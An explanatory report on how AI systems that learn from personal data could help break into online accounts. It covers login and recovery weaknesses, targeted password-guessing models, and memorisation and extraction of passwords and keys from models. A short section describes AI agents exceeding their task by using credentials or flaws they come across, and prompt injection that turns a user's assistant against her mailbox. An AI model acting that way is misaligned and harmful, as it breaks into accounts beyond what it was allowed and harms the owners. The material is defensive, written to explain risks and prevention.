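# How AI systems trained on personal data could break into user accounts, and how to prevent it

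## How accounts are protected and how personal data reach a model

Account takeover means gaining control of someone else's online account. Criminals did this long before language models existed, by guessing passwords, buying stolen ones and tricking people into revealing them. AI systems change the problem in two ways. First, a model that has learned from a person's messages, habits, voice or old passwords can help an attacker impersonate that person. Second, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, can find ways into accounts that nobody showed it. How much either matters depends on how the account is protected, and an ordinary email account illustrates most of the protections involved.

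Suppose a woman has an email account with a large provider, protected by a password and perhaps a code from her phone. The account holds years of letters and receipts. It also receives password reset links for her shopping, airline and social network accounts, so anyone who can read her email can request those links and set new passwords.

*The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024 and found that 49 let a user in on a single proof of identity (2FA, or two-factor authentication, requires two kinds). At 8 of those 49, anyone with access to the user's mailbox can log in with a code or link that the site emails. Including password resets raises the number to 44, or 89.8 per cent. *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, an older survey of 239 busy sites by Li, Chen and colleagues, put the share of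 sites where mailbox access is enough at 81.1 or 89.1 per cent, depending on which of its two counts is used. These figures describe what the sites' rules permit. A real thief would succeed somewhat less often, because many sites also block or question a login from an unfamiliar device or place. Wang and colleagues left such checks out because outsiders can rarely see how a site has set them.

An intruder can set up a forwarding rule in a mailbox and keep receiving copies of all incoming mail, including password resets, without staying logged in. The NCSC, the UK's national cyber security centre, advises victims to look for forwarding rules they don't want. Email accounts also need a recovery method of their own, since a reset link is no use in a mailbox its owner is locked out of. *Web password recovery* (2018) explains that email providers therefore commonly ask users to register a second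 address. That may be an old address the user no longer checks, and if it has passed to somebody else, that person will receive the reset message.

### A login, step by step

A login starts with an identifier, the name under which the site keeps the account. This is usually an email address or phone number. It offers no protection, and Wang and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker has it. Credentials protect the account. A credential is anything that proves to a system who is logging in.

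Security engineers divide credentials into three kinds, called factors: something the person knows, such as a password, something she has, and something that is part of her body. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only factor and at least 8 if it is used with a second factor. NIST's rules bind federal services and influence many others. A second factor of a different kind adds protection because an attacker has to steal it in a different way. A second password would add little, since whatever exposed the first might well expose it too.

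The most common physical item used to prove identity at login is a phone that produces one-time codes. During setup, the phone and the site share a secret key. At each login, both combine that key with the current time in a cryptographic function and shorten the result to as few as six digits, and the site checks that the two results match. NIST requires the code to change at least every two minutes, and someone who sees one code cannot work out the next. But because the owner types the code, an impostor's site can capture it and pass it to the real site while it is still valid. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore do not count any typed code as resistant to phishing (tricking a person into logging in at an impostor's site). A passkey, a cryptographic login key that works only on the site it was made for, does not have this weakness.

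Two measurements of the same face or fingerprint are never exactly alike, so a system that checks bodily factors accepts any sample close enough to the stored one and will sometimes accept the wrong person. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons, permits biometrics only alongside a physical device, and forbids voice comparison. Its definition of biometrics also includes typing speed, mouse movements, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone. Biometrics therefore overlap with rich personal data, meaning detailed records of one person such as mail, messages, photos, voice, location, typing or browsing. Such records very probably include a person's face and voice, even if she has carefully kept her password out of them.

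After the checks succeed, the site gives the browser a session token, a random value that the browser presents with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. NIST's *Session Management* calls for at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values, too many to guess. But the site usually accepts the token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies it from the user's computer can get into the account without the password or the second factor.

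An access token lets one program use another service on someone's behalf, such as when a calendar application reads their mailbox. NIST warns that the token may remain valid long after the person has left, and forbids services from treating it as evidence that the person is still there.

The last step is account recovery, which restores access when the owner loses a credential. NIST recognises four general methods: a code that the owner saved earlier, a code that the site sends to a registered address, a code that goes to a trusted contact, and a new check of identity documents. An emailed code may stay valid for 24 hours, and a texted code for ten minutes. To recover an account with two-factor protection, the owner must provide two codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and a credential she still has, or repeat the identity check.

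Commercial practice is looser. Of the 33 sites where Wang and colleagues could switch on two-factor login, 54.5 per cent would still reset the password for anyone who controlled the mailbox. A new password does not by itself open such an account, since the second factor remains, but sometimes the same channel serves both purposes. Wang and colleagues write the problem as logic. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and S for a code sent by text message. The login rule is then

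X ⇐ P ∧ S,

which means that password and code together are sufficient for access. If the site also resets a forgotten password by text message, it has a second rule, P ⇐ S. Putting S in place of P in the first rule leaves X ⇐ S. The owner believes that she has two locks, and one text message opens both. The researchers found this kind of weak link on live sites.

### Two kinds of guessing

A well-run site keeps no copy of the password. It keeps the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and impractical to reverse. When the owner chooses a password *p*, the site draws a random value *s*, called the salt, and stores *s* together with

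*h* = H(*p*, *s*, *c*),

where *c* is a cost factor that sets how much work each run of H takes. At the next login the site repeats the calculation on whatever the visitor typed and compares the result with *h*. Because of the salt, two customers with the same password have different hashes, and an attacker cannot test one guess against every account with a single calculation.

Online guessing means trying passwords at the live login page, where the site can limit the number of tries. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures for one credential on one account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

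To guess passwords offline, an attacker needs a stolen copy of the password database. He then runs H on his own machines and compares the results with the stolen hashes, so only computing power limits the number of guesses. If the cost factor holds his hardware to 1,000 guesses a second, which is slow, he still gets 86.4 million guesses at one account in a day. A password must therefore lie outside his best 86 million guesses to survive a day of this attack, compared with his best 100 for the online attack. Doubling the cost factor's work halves the number of offline guesses he can make in a day. NIST also recommends a step that uses a secret key, which the site stores apart from the database. Offline guessing is impractical as long as the thief lacks that key.

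However, raw speed matters less than one might think from these numbers. Fifteen lower-case letters picked at random allow about 1.7 × 10²¹ combinations, and an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 53 billion years to try them all. Guessing works because people don't pick at random but use names, dates and small changes to older passwords. An attacker therefore gains far more by trying likely candidates first than by buying faster machines. Personal data can improve that ordering, which helps most in online guessing, where the attacker has only a handful of tries.

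In credential stuffing, an attacker takes email addresses and passwords leaked from one site and uses a program to try each pair at other sites, in case people reused their passwords. Slow password hashing at the other sites doesn't prevent this, because a reused password is correct on the first try. A limit on failed logins per account does little when the program tries each account only once. In October 2023, the genetic-testing company 23andMe disclosed that attackers had entered accounts this way. The incident exposed profile data of about 6.9 million users.

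### How personal data reach a model

A model can get personal data from general training, from tuning on one person's records, or by reading those records when it is used. These routes leave the data in different places, so they create different risks for an account.

In general training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using text from many people. All users of the finished model share the same weights, so a private detail that the model has retained could in principle reach a stranger. Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini assistant, states in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the company trains on limited information, such as users' prompts and the model's responses, after taking steps to filter or obfuscate personal data.

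Tuning continues training a finished model on one person's records. A developer might tune a model on a customer's sent mail so that it drafts replies as she would write them. The model's weights would then encode her habits of phrasing and possibly some facts from her mail, so anyone who obtained a copy of the model could imitate her writing without access to her mailbox. By contrast, Google's assistant, Gemini, "doesn't train directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or Google Photos library, according to Woodward's post.

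Gemini can read personal data when it answers a question, so its weights do not have to contain them. The feature that Woodward describes, which Google launched as a US beta in January 2026, connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user turns it on. When Woodward needed his van's number plate at a tyre shop, Gemini found it in one of his photographs, and it identified the van's exact trim from his email. The system retrieved both facts and gave them to the model along with his question. An assistant's memory, meaning the notes it keeps from earlier conversations, works on the same principle.

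The word "directly" matters because Google trains on responses, and a response can quote a number plate. Only the filtering step keeps that number out of the weights, and the post gives no measure of how well the filtering works. Google (2026) says more broadly of the assistant built into Gmail that the company does not train its foundational models on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail processes only what a request needs and does not keep the data afterwards.

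Promises about training, though, only partly protect an account. An assistant with permission to read a mailbox can read the password-reset links that arrive there, even if no model has ever trained on the mail. Training affects what a stranger might later extract from the model, but anyone who gains control of the assistant can use its access to the mailbox immediately.

### Who is behind the takeover

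In the simplest case, a person who wants to break into an account uses a model as a tool, for example to rank password guesses or imitate a friend's writing. The intention is the person's own, and the company that runs the model can refuse their requests and close their account with the company.

An AI agent can go beyond its task and break into a system even when its user has no bad intent. Asked to repair a program or finish a test, the agent may use a password it came across or a flaw it found to enter a system outside the task. Screening users for bad intent does not help in such cases. The risk depends on which systems the agent can reach and who is watching it.

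An attacker can also use prompt injection to misuse the victim's own assistant. He places instructions in a web page, message or file that the assistant will read, and the assistant wrongly follows them. He does not need her password or phone. The mail provider receives a request with a valid access token from a program she authorised, and its records show no failed login.

The routes into an account therefore differ both in the data they require and in the step of the login they defeat.

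| Route into the account | What the route needs | Step it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Names, dates, older passwords | Password |
| Memorised secrets | A password or key that stood in a model's training text | Password, or the access key of a program |
| Impersonation | Voice, photographs, writing style, knowledge of contacts | Second factor or account recovery; the password too, if the owner gives it away |
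| Software flaws | Often no personal data; the code or a running copy of the service | Any step, depending on the flaw |
| Exposed credentials | Leaked passwords, access keys or session tokens | Password or session |
| An agent that exceeds its task | Credentials or flaws that it meets while working | Any step |
| An assistant that already holds access | A message or page that the assistant will read | None: the owner has already logged in |

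## Guessing a person's password from what is known about them

Targeted guessing means guessing one person's password from information about that person. The attacker starts with information x, such as a name and birth year or a password the person once used at another site. For each candidate password w, he estimates P(w | x), the probability that a person with information x chose w, and then tries the candidates from most to least probable. If his estimates are right, no other order opens more accounts in the same number of tries.

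The true password's position in that order is its guess number. Adjei and Vargas Martin (2026), in *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, define success within a budget of k guesses as

S(k) = (users whose guess number is k or less) ÷ (all users tested).

A success rate of 25 per cent within 100 guesses means that making 100 guesses at each account would open a quarter of the accounts. A password that is not on the attacker's list counts as a failure, however many guesses are allowed.

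A small invented example shows what personal information does to the ranking. A woman named Nora, whose birth year is 1987, has the password nora1987. Suppose that one person in 200 uses a first name followed by a birth year, that one in 1,000 has the name Nora, and that one in 70 has that birth year. For an attacker who knows nothing about her, the probability of this password is

1/200 × 1/1,000 × 1/70 = 1/14,000,000.

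An attacker who knows her name and birth year can drop the last two factors, because for her the pattern produces only one password. The probability rises 70,000-fold, to 1/200. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 200 passwords can have a probability of 1/200 or more. If the attacker tries the most likely passwords first, nora1987 must therefore be among the first 200 guesses. If the passwords ranked above it together cover only a tenth of people like her, there are fewer than 20 of them. Without the personal information, the same reasoning shows only that the password is among the first 14 million guesses, far too many for a login page.

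### Names, dates and old passwords

Ding Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a family of models called TarGuess in 2016. One of them, TarGuess-I, works from personal details. It treats a password as a template filled with pieces, where a template might be "first name, then birth year" or "city, then two digits". Adjei and Vargas Martin write the probability for a model of this type as

P(w | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Π_j P(w_j | z, x),

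where z is a template and w_j is the piece in its j-th slot. The sum is there because one password can fit several templates. The model estimates the probabilities by counting how often each template and piece occurs in its training passwords.

How easily a password can be guessed depends more on predictable templates than on the personal content in it. Adjei and Vargas Martin built passwords from random four-character fragments of users' details and inserted a random digit and symbol at random places. When the passwords contained four fragments, their strongest attacking model almost never guessed correctly in its early attempts, even when the researchers made sure that the right password was on its list. Most of the test records were synthetic, so the result is little evidence of how people would use such a scheme. It does show that personal material can be hard to guess when it is combined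 at random, which people rarely do on their own.

The richer line of research starts from a person's old password. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang cite surveys in which 20 to 59 per cent of users reused a password unchanged and 21 to 33 per cent made slight changes to an existing one. Das and colleagues published the first method for guessing changed passwords in 2014, which applied eight kinds of change in the same order for everybody. TarGuess-II, the model in Wang's TarGuess family that starts from an old password, learned from leaked data how likely each change is, so it could try the common ones first. It treated the letters, digits and symbols of a password as separate segments, considered additions and deletions within and between them, and mixed in a list of popular passwords for people who abandon the old one.

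In 2019, Pal and colleagues replaced these hand-built segments with a neural network that predicts a series of edits, such as deleting the first character or adding a digit at the end. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the edits that turn the old password into w, then

P(w | x) = Π_i P(e_i | x, e₁, …, e_{i−1}).

This works well for small changes, but each further edit multiplies the total by another number below 1. Xiu and Wang (2024), in *PointerGuess*, give the example of a user who changes IloveMacOP to MacOP6789. A person would think of this as one change, keeping the end and adding some digits, but the edit model needs five deletions and four insertions. Pal and colleagues had also trained their network only on pairs of passwords at most four edits apart, so its training included no change this large. *Pass2Edit* (2023) improved the method by making the network account for the effect of each edit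 on the password before choosing the next. It guessed the passwords of 24.2 per cent of common users and 11.7 per cent of "security-savvy" users within 100 tries.

Xiu and Wang's model, PointerGuess, drops edits and writes the new password one character at a time. At each position it can copy a character from the old password or generate a fresh one:

P(next character) = λ × P_copy + (1 − λ) × P_new.

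The network sets λ, the weight given to copying, afresh at every step. For example, if λ is 0.8 and the character M has a probability of 0.12 from copying and 0.005 from fresh generation, its total probability is 0.097. Copying a long stretch no longer requires a long chain of edits, and Xiu and Wang could train on every pair of passwords, including very different ones. They reported success rates within 100 guesses of 25.21 per cent for common users and 12.34 per cent for security-savvy users, excluding people who had reused the old password unchanged. Including those people raises the rates to 48.30 and 28.42 per cent.

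### Why large changes are hard to guess

Li and Wang argue that most of these models still fail to guess the new password when a person changes Shark0301 to Bear03. The two passwords share few characters, although the person only swapped one animal for another and shortened the number. Earlier researchers had mostly trained their networks on pairs of similar passwords, so the networks learned little beyond making small alterations.

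KNNGuess, the model that Li and Wang presented in February 2026, deals with this by looking up examples while it guesses. During preparation, a network reads an old password together with the beginning of the new one and turns them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the situation. The program stores that vector along with the character that really came next. When it later has to guess, it finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and lets their characters vote, with closer examples counting for more. It then combines the vote with the network's own prediction:

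P(next character) = a × P_network + b × P_neighbours + c × P_segment,

where a, b and c add up to 1 and P_segment comes from a similar search that considers only the run of letters or digits now being written. The stored examples include dissimilar pairs, so an unusual kind of change can still influence a guess even if the network has learned to give it almost no weight.

Li and Wang ran the older models on the same data, so their comparison is fairer than one across separate papers. The table shows the share of passwords guessed within 100 tries, excluding those that users had reused unchanged.

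| Model | Common users | Security-savvy users |
|---|---|---|
| TarGuess-II (2016) | 20.92% | 7.06% |
| Pal and colleagues (2019) | 15.28% | 6.04% |
| *Pass2Edit* (2023) | 23.46% | 9.67% |
| PointerGuess (2024) | 22.12% | 8.58% |
| KNNGuess (2026) | 25.40% | 10.26% |

Ten years of work, most of it on neural networks, raised the success rate for common users by about four and a half percentage points over TarGuess-II, a statistical model from 2016. The model by Pal and colleagues does worse than TarGuess-II, partly because it lacks a list of popular passwords. When Li and Wang gave every model such a list in four of their tests, the Pal model did nearly as well as TarGuess-II.

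Most large password changes also remain too hard to guess. Of about 35,000 passwords that KNNGuess guessed in one analysis, only 636 were large changes of the shark-to-bear type, while 6,370 were popular passwords. Adding the lookup still raised the underlying network's success by an average of about a third at 1,000 guesses. Most of that benefit must therefore have come from ordinary changes rather than the difficult ones the method was designed for.

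Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the tests differ. PointerGuess guessed 12.34 per cent of security-savvy users' passwords in its inventors' tests but 8.58 per cent in Li and Wang's, which used a different set of sites. Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) found in *MAYA* that inconsistent testing had also prevented meaningful comparison between models for untargeted guessing, so they built a common test.

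### Language models tuned on passwords

All of these networks were built only for passwords. Zou, An and Wang instead tuned general language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to guess passwords. They presented the result, PassLLM, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (August 2025).

Tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each large table of weights W as it is and learns only a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A:

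W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, the correction contains only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The model keeps what it learned from general text, and the correction adapts it to the way people write passwords.

Zou and colleagues tested four scenarios on 11 sets of real passwords: the attacker knows nothing about the individual, has personal details, has an old password, or has personal details and one or more old passwords. With personal details alone, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54 to 31.63 per cent of "common users" within 100 tries. That was 15.10 to 45.98 per cent better than the leading earlier model. These improvements must be relative, since the largest exceeds PassLLM's highest success rate.

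"Common users" probably means users of particular websites rather than a cross-section of the public. Li and Wang, whose paper shares an author with PassLLM, apply the label by website, regardless of how carefully each person chooses passwords. They class users of 000Webhost, a web hosting company, as security-savvy because most of them run websites. They class users of the other individual sites as common, including those of CSDN, a forum for programmers.

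Li and Wang's data come from five Chinese-language sites, five English-language sites and two large collections that mix many countries and services. Four of the five Chinese leaks date from December 2011. If PassLLM's data are similar, as the shared authorship suggests, its success rates mainly reflect Chinese- and English-speaking users of sites whose data leaked, some of whom chose their passwords fifteen or more years ago. Passwords could be much harder to guess for people who use a password manager or speak another language.

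The results also suggest that an old password helps an attacker more than biographical facts do. KNNGuess opened 47.10 per cent of common users' accounts within 100 tries when the tests included unchanged passwords, well above PassLLM's best result from personal details, although the two studies used different tests. Combining old passwords with personal details is more effective still. PassLLM did better than its nearest rival by 13.44 to 36.14 per cent when both models had both kinds of data, and Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MDIGuess*, argue that studies which treat each source separately underestimate how vulnerable passwords are. None of these studies gave a model somebody's whole mailbox or photo library, but an old password left in an email probably endangers its owner more than the birthdays and pet names around it.

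### What happens without tuning

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, got a far more reassuring result. They gave three small language models, none specially trained on passwords, 20,000 invented user profiles with names, birth dates, hobbies and similar details, and asked for ten likely passwords per profile. The best model, TinyLlama, found 1.34 per cent of the passwords in ten guesses. A simple rule-based program found 21.9 per cent according to the paper's results table, or 33.07 per cent according to its discussion.

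Even the low score overstates how well the models would do on a real login page, which requires an exact match. The researchers ignored capital letters and symbols when they compared guesses with passwords. When they counted only exact matches, the models found no passwords.

The experiment is nevertheless weak evidence that language models guess badly. Rehman and colleagues do not explain how they made up the passwords. Since a rule-based program found a fifth of them in ten tries, they almost certainly followed simple rules, and real people's passwords are less regular. The test therefore mostly measures how closely each method's rules match the ones used to create the data. Two of the models have about a billion weights and the third has fewer, so all three are tiny by current standards. The researchers also limited each answer to between 50 and 80 tokens, or word fragments, which leaves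 little room for ten passwords. One model scored 0.57 per cent whether it had one guess, five or ten, as one would expect if it usually produced only one usable guess.

The study shows that small models don't become good at guessing passwords just by reading a profile. We can't infer from it how a large current model would do without tuning. A later section discusses a case of password guessing by Google's Gemini.

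Model size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with only 117 million weights, on about 9.5 million leaked passwords. This took 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. With 100 million guesses, the tuned model produced 22.53 per cent of the passwords in a test set, compared with 19.37 per cent for an earlier model trained only on passwords. Anand and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-2's knowledge of language. But their model was also larger and went through its training data three times instead of once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

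This model guessed without information about individuals and needed 100 million guesses to reach a success rate similar to KNNGuess's after 100. The gap overstates how much knowing an old password helps, because the GPT-2 test left out every password that had appeared in training, which removed the popular ones that are easiest to guess. Even so, the contrast shows why targeted guessing is the greater concern at a login page.

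### A site with a million accounts

A success rate of 25 or 47 per cent is easier to judge as a number of accounts. Suppose a site has a million ordinary users, each with one password, and an attacker has an old password from another site for each of them. Li and Wang's results for common users, including unchanged passwords, give the totals below. Every model tries the old password first, so the first-guess figure is the average share of unchanged passwords in the relevant tests.

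| Guesses at each account | Further accounts opened | Average per guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293,000 | 293,000 |
| 2 to 10 | 137,000 | 15,000 |
| 11 to 100 | 41,000 | 460 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 36,000 | 40 |

With 100 guesses per account, the attacker opens about 471,000 accounts. If the site allows only ten, he opens about 430,000. The lower limit protects about 41,000 accounts, but not the 293,000 users whose old password still works. To protect them, the site must refuse passwords known from leaks, which a later section covers.

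A lower limit helps more where people have changed their passwords. Among a million common users who have all changed theirs, reducing the limit from 100 guesses to ten cuts the number of accounts opened by 22 per cent, from 254,000 to 197,000. Among a million security-savvy users, it cuts the number by 42 per cent, from about 103,000 to 59,000. More careful users have more of their passwords far down the attacker's list, where a limit can keep the attacker from reaching them.

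The period over which the site counts failures matters too. Li and Wang cite measurements in which ten of the busiest websites allowed between 120 and 1,440 login attempts a day. At the upper end, an attacker could make 1,000 guesses at an account in a day. Computing power would not limit the attacker much either. KNNGuess produced 903 guesses a second on one workstation, so generating 100 guesses for each of a million accounts would take about 31 hours.

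These totals are close to a worst case. If the attacker has an old password for only one user in ten, he can open about 47,000 accounts with 100 guesses per account, instead of 471,000. If he has personal details for everyone but no old passwords, he can open 125,000 to 316,000, based on PassLLM's range of success rates. The calculation also assumes that a correct password is enough to get in, with no second factor and no check for an unfamiliar device. An attacker who used all 100 guesses on every account he failed to open would cause more than 50 million failed logins, which a site has a good chance of noticing.

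### Video of someone typing

An attacker with a stolen password database doesn't face these limits, and video of the person typing can help them guess the password. In *Watch and Crack*, Orenbach and Wool (2026) used Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses to film people typing passwords on their phones. The camera did not need to see what was on the screen. Software tracked the fingertips, detected when they touched the screen and estimated which keys they could have hit.

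For each touch, the software spreads probability over the nearby keys, with the most on the key closest to the fingertip. It then combines this estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the video. The prior comes from 2.19 billion leaked passwords and records how often each key occurs at each position in a password of that length. It contains nothing about the person in the video. The two estimates combine by multiplication:

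P(key) ∝ P_video(key) × P_prior(key).

For instance, if E and R are equally likely based on the video, but E is three times as common at that position, the combined estimate for E is 75 per cent.

Sixteen participants typed nine human-chosen passwords and nine random ones from a password manager. Adding the video to the prior reduced the search for human-chosen passwords by 20 to 60 bits, where each bit halves the number of guesses. Orenbach and Wool estimate that an attacker could crack human-chosen passwords of up to 16 characters in hours to days. The prior helped little with random passwords, but with the video alone an attacker could crack those of up to 13 characters within an hour. Random passwords of 14 characters or more would still take centuries.

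These times apply only when the software has counted the keystrokes correctly, which it did in 77.8 per cent of cases overall but only about 30 per cent for the two fastest typists. These figures are not the share of passwords cracked. The method worked best from the front and at distances of up to 1.8 metres, and the participants sat fairly still and had practised each password. It would be much harder to use on a crowded train, and tilting the phone towards one's body should defeat it.

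A larger limitation is that the attacker must already have the stolen hash of the person's password. Orenbach and Wool assume that he can test 10 billion guesses a second against it, which is realistic only if the site used a fast hash function. At that speed he can make 36 trillion guesses in an hour, far more than any login page would allow. With the slow hash from the previous section, which limits him to 1,000 guesses a second, that many guesses would take more than 1,100 years.

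## Secrets and personal details that models memorise

If a password or access key appeared in a model's training text, the model might reproduce it, so an attacker may not have to guess it. A model has memorised specific training text when it retains that text and can later reproduce it.

### Why a text predictor retains a rare string

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable, which reduces a quantity called the loss. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_n, the loss is

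L = −Σ_i log₂ P(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}).

A model can lower its loss on ordinary prose by learning grammar and general knowledge, which also help with other text, but neither helps it predict a random number. If the model has learned only that six digits come next, it gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10, for a total loss of about 19.9 bits. It can reduce this loss only by storing something about those particular digits.

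In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number. The network had not simply stored all the news, since it still held the secret in a similar test where the researchers shrank it to well under the size of the compressed news text.

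Excessive training didn't cause the memorisation either. In another test, memorisation peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when the network also did best on text it had never seen.

### Measuring what a model has retained

Carlini and colleagues measure memorisation by placing a random secret, called a canary, in the training text. After training, they rank all possible secrets of the same format by the probability the model gives them. If R is the set of possible secrets, then

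exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the true secret).

For a six-digit code, |R| is a million and log₂ |R| is about 19.9. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits. A code the model never saw would rank around 500,000 on average, and the exposure at that rank is 1 bit.

Partial memorisation can be enough to let an attacker break into an account. If a fixed six-digit PIN has an exposure of 13.3 bits, it is among the attacker's first 100 guesses, and NIST allows up to 100. A random key of 32 letters and digits is much safer because it has about 190 bits of entropy, so even an exposure of 100 bits would leave about 2⁹⁰ candidates to try.

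Measuring exposure requires access to the probabilities a model assigns, but many commercial services return only text. A model may also rank a secret first and still not produce it in normal use. In one test, the canary began with a 2, but the network assigned the highest probability to 0 as the first digit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure because it can catch slight memorisation that tests of generated text miss. The measure is more useful for auditing a model during development than for predicting what an outsider could obtain. It also works for other kinds of personal data, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

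### What raises the risk

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how repetition in training data affects whether a model reproduces personal details. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion weights on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

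Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9 per cent of the values that appeared in five training records, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4 per cent. With ten appearances, the rates were 88.1 and 64.4 per cent. Gemma-3-1B stayed near zero at ten appearances but reached 61.7 per cent at 50. The differences between repetition levels did not come from some values being easier to remember. When the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the same 50 values at each level, it reproduced none at one appearance and 90 per cent at ten. Training made three passes over the data, so a value that appeared in five records went through the model 15 times.

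Repetition predicted memorisation much less well in real hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge reports. How often a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when each training step changed its weights about ten times as much as usual.

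The task probably explains the difference. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the private values, whereas the names appeared only in the input text for Szep and colleagues' models. Tuning a model on support conversations in which agents repeat customers' details back to them is closer to what Noor and colleagues did.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that extracting a string tends to take less effort from larger models and more effort if the string is longer. Length matters because the probability of producing a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces a ten-token secret 35 per cent of the time and a 50-token secret 0.5 per cent of the time. Szep and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced more personal details. Tuning usually increased the number of details that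 smaller models reproduced, but it did not do so consistently in models of 8 to 12 billion weights.

Training on a single person's records combines several of these risks, because the dataset is small and the developer usually trains on it repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual employees at Enron, the failed energy company whose emails a US regulator published. They extracted three of the ten card and social security numbers in the emails from the models.

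The researchers found far less memorisation in Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. A canary that appeared 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10 bits, and they could not extract it.

### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a memorised string out of a model. Membership inference is a weaker attack, in which the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, an attacker might learn that a model trained on a clinic's records had seen somebody's file, without learning a password in the file.

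Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known attacks for telling whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's loss on that record is closer to the target model's. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it rates a random training record as more likely to be training data than a random outside record, so 0.5 is chance. When models were trained for one pass over a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, training for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

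The review *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes membership attacks on tuned models as markedly more effective than attacks on general training data. But success at membership inference is a poor guide to extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. In Noor and colleagues' tests, one score separated training records from others with an AUC above 0.96 for several models, but it predicted which values the researchers could extract with an AUC of only 0.54. Developers who want to know whether passwords can leak therefore have to test extraction directly.

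### Extraction from finished models

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attackers recovered hundreds of training passages verbatim, some rare and sensitive, without access to the models' internals. *Leaking LoRa* (2025) describes how GitHub's programming assistant Copilot later reproduced access keys that developers had written into their code.

An attacker can extract personal details from a model without knowing anything about the victims. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 prompts that contained no personal information. Its replies included an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron mail in its training data. The researchers checked the addresses against that data because a model can easily invent plausible ones. An email address only identifies an account, so an attacker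 would still need a credential to break in.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, tried to extract API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services. They tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. Using only the models' text output, they recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per hundred, depending on the model. Taking just each model's most likely answer recovered 28 to 44. These rates come from small training sets full of keys, so they don't apply to a general model trained on trillions of words.

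Zhao and colleagues also reported six keys from the deployed models GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B. They found each key in public code on GitHub, which suggests that the models had not invented them. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the keys still worked. These examples demonstrate memorisation, but they do not show that the models gave access to anything new, because an attacker could have found the same keys by searching GitHub.

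### Live credentials in training text

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports a scan by Truffle Security, a company that develops software for finding exposed credentials. The company scanned 2.67 billion pages in one archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for training, and found 11,908 different credentials that still worked. These appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand, and 63 per cent of the credentials appeared on more than one page. One key appeared 57,029 times.

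The company later scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and training data. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Of the credentials, 44 per cent were in more than one dataset.

Some keys came from conversations with chatbots. In one case, somebody pasted a key into ChatGPT, a research project published the conversation, and others copied it into 1,131 datasets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different real keys in users' chatbot prompts, some of them still in use. According to *Leaking LoRa*, passwords also reach private tuning data when employees save them in documents and when customers give them to support staff, even when asked not to.

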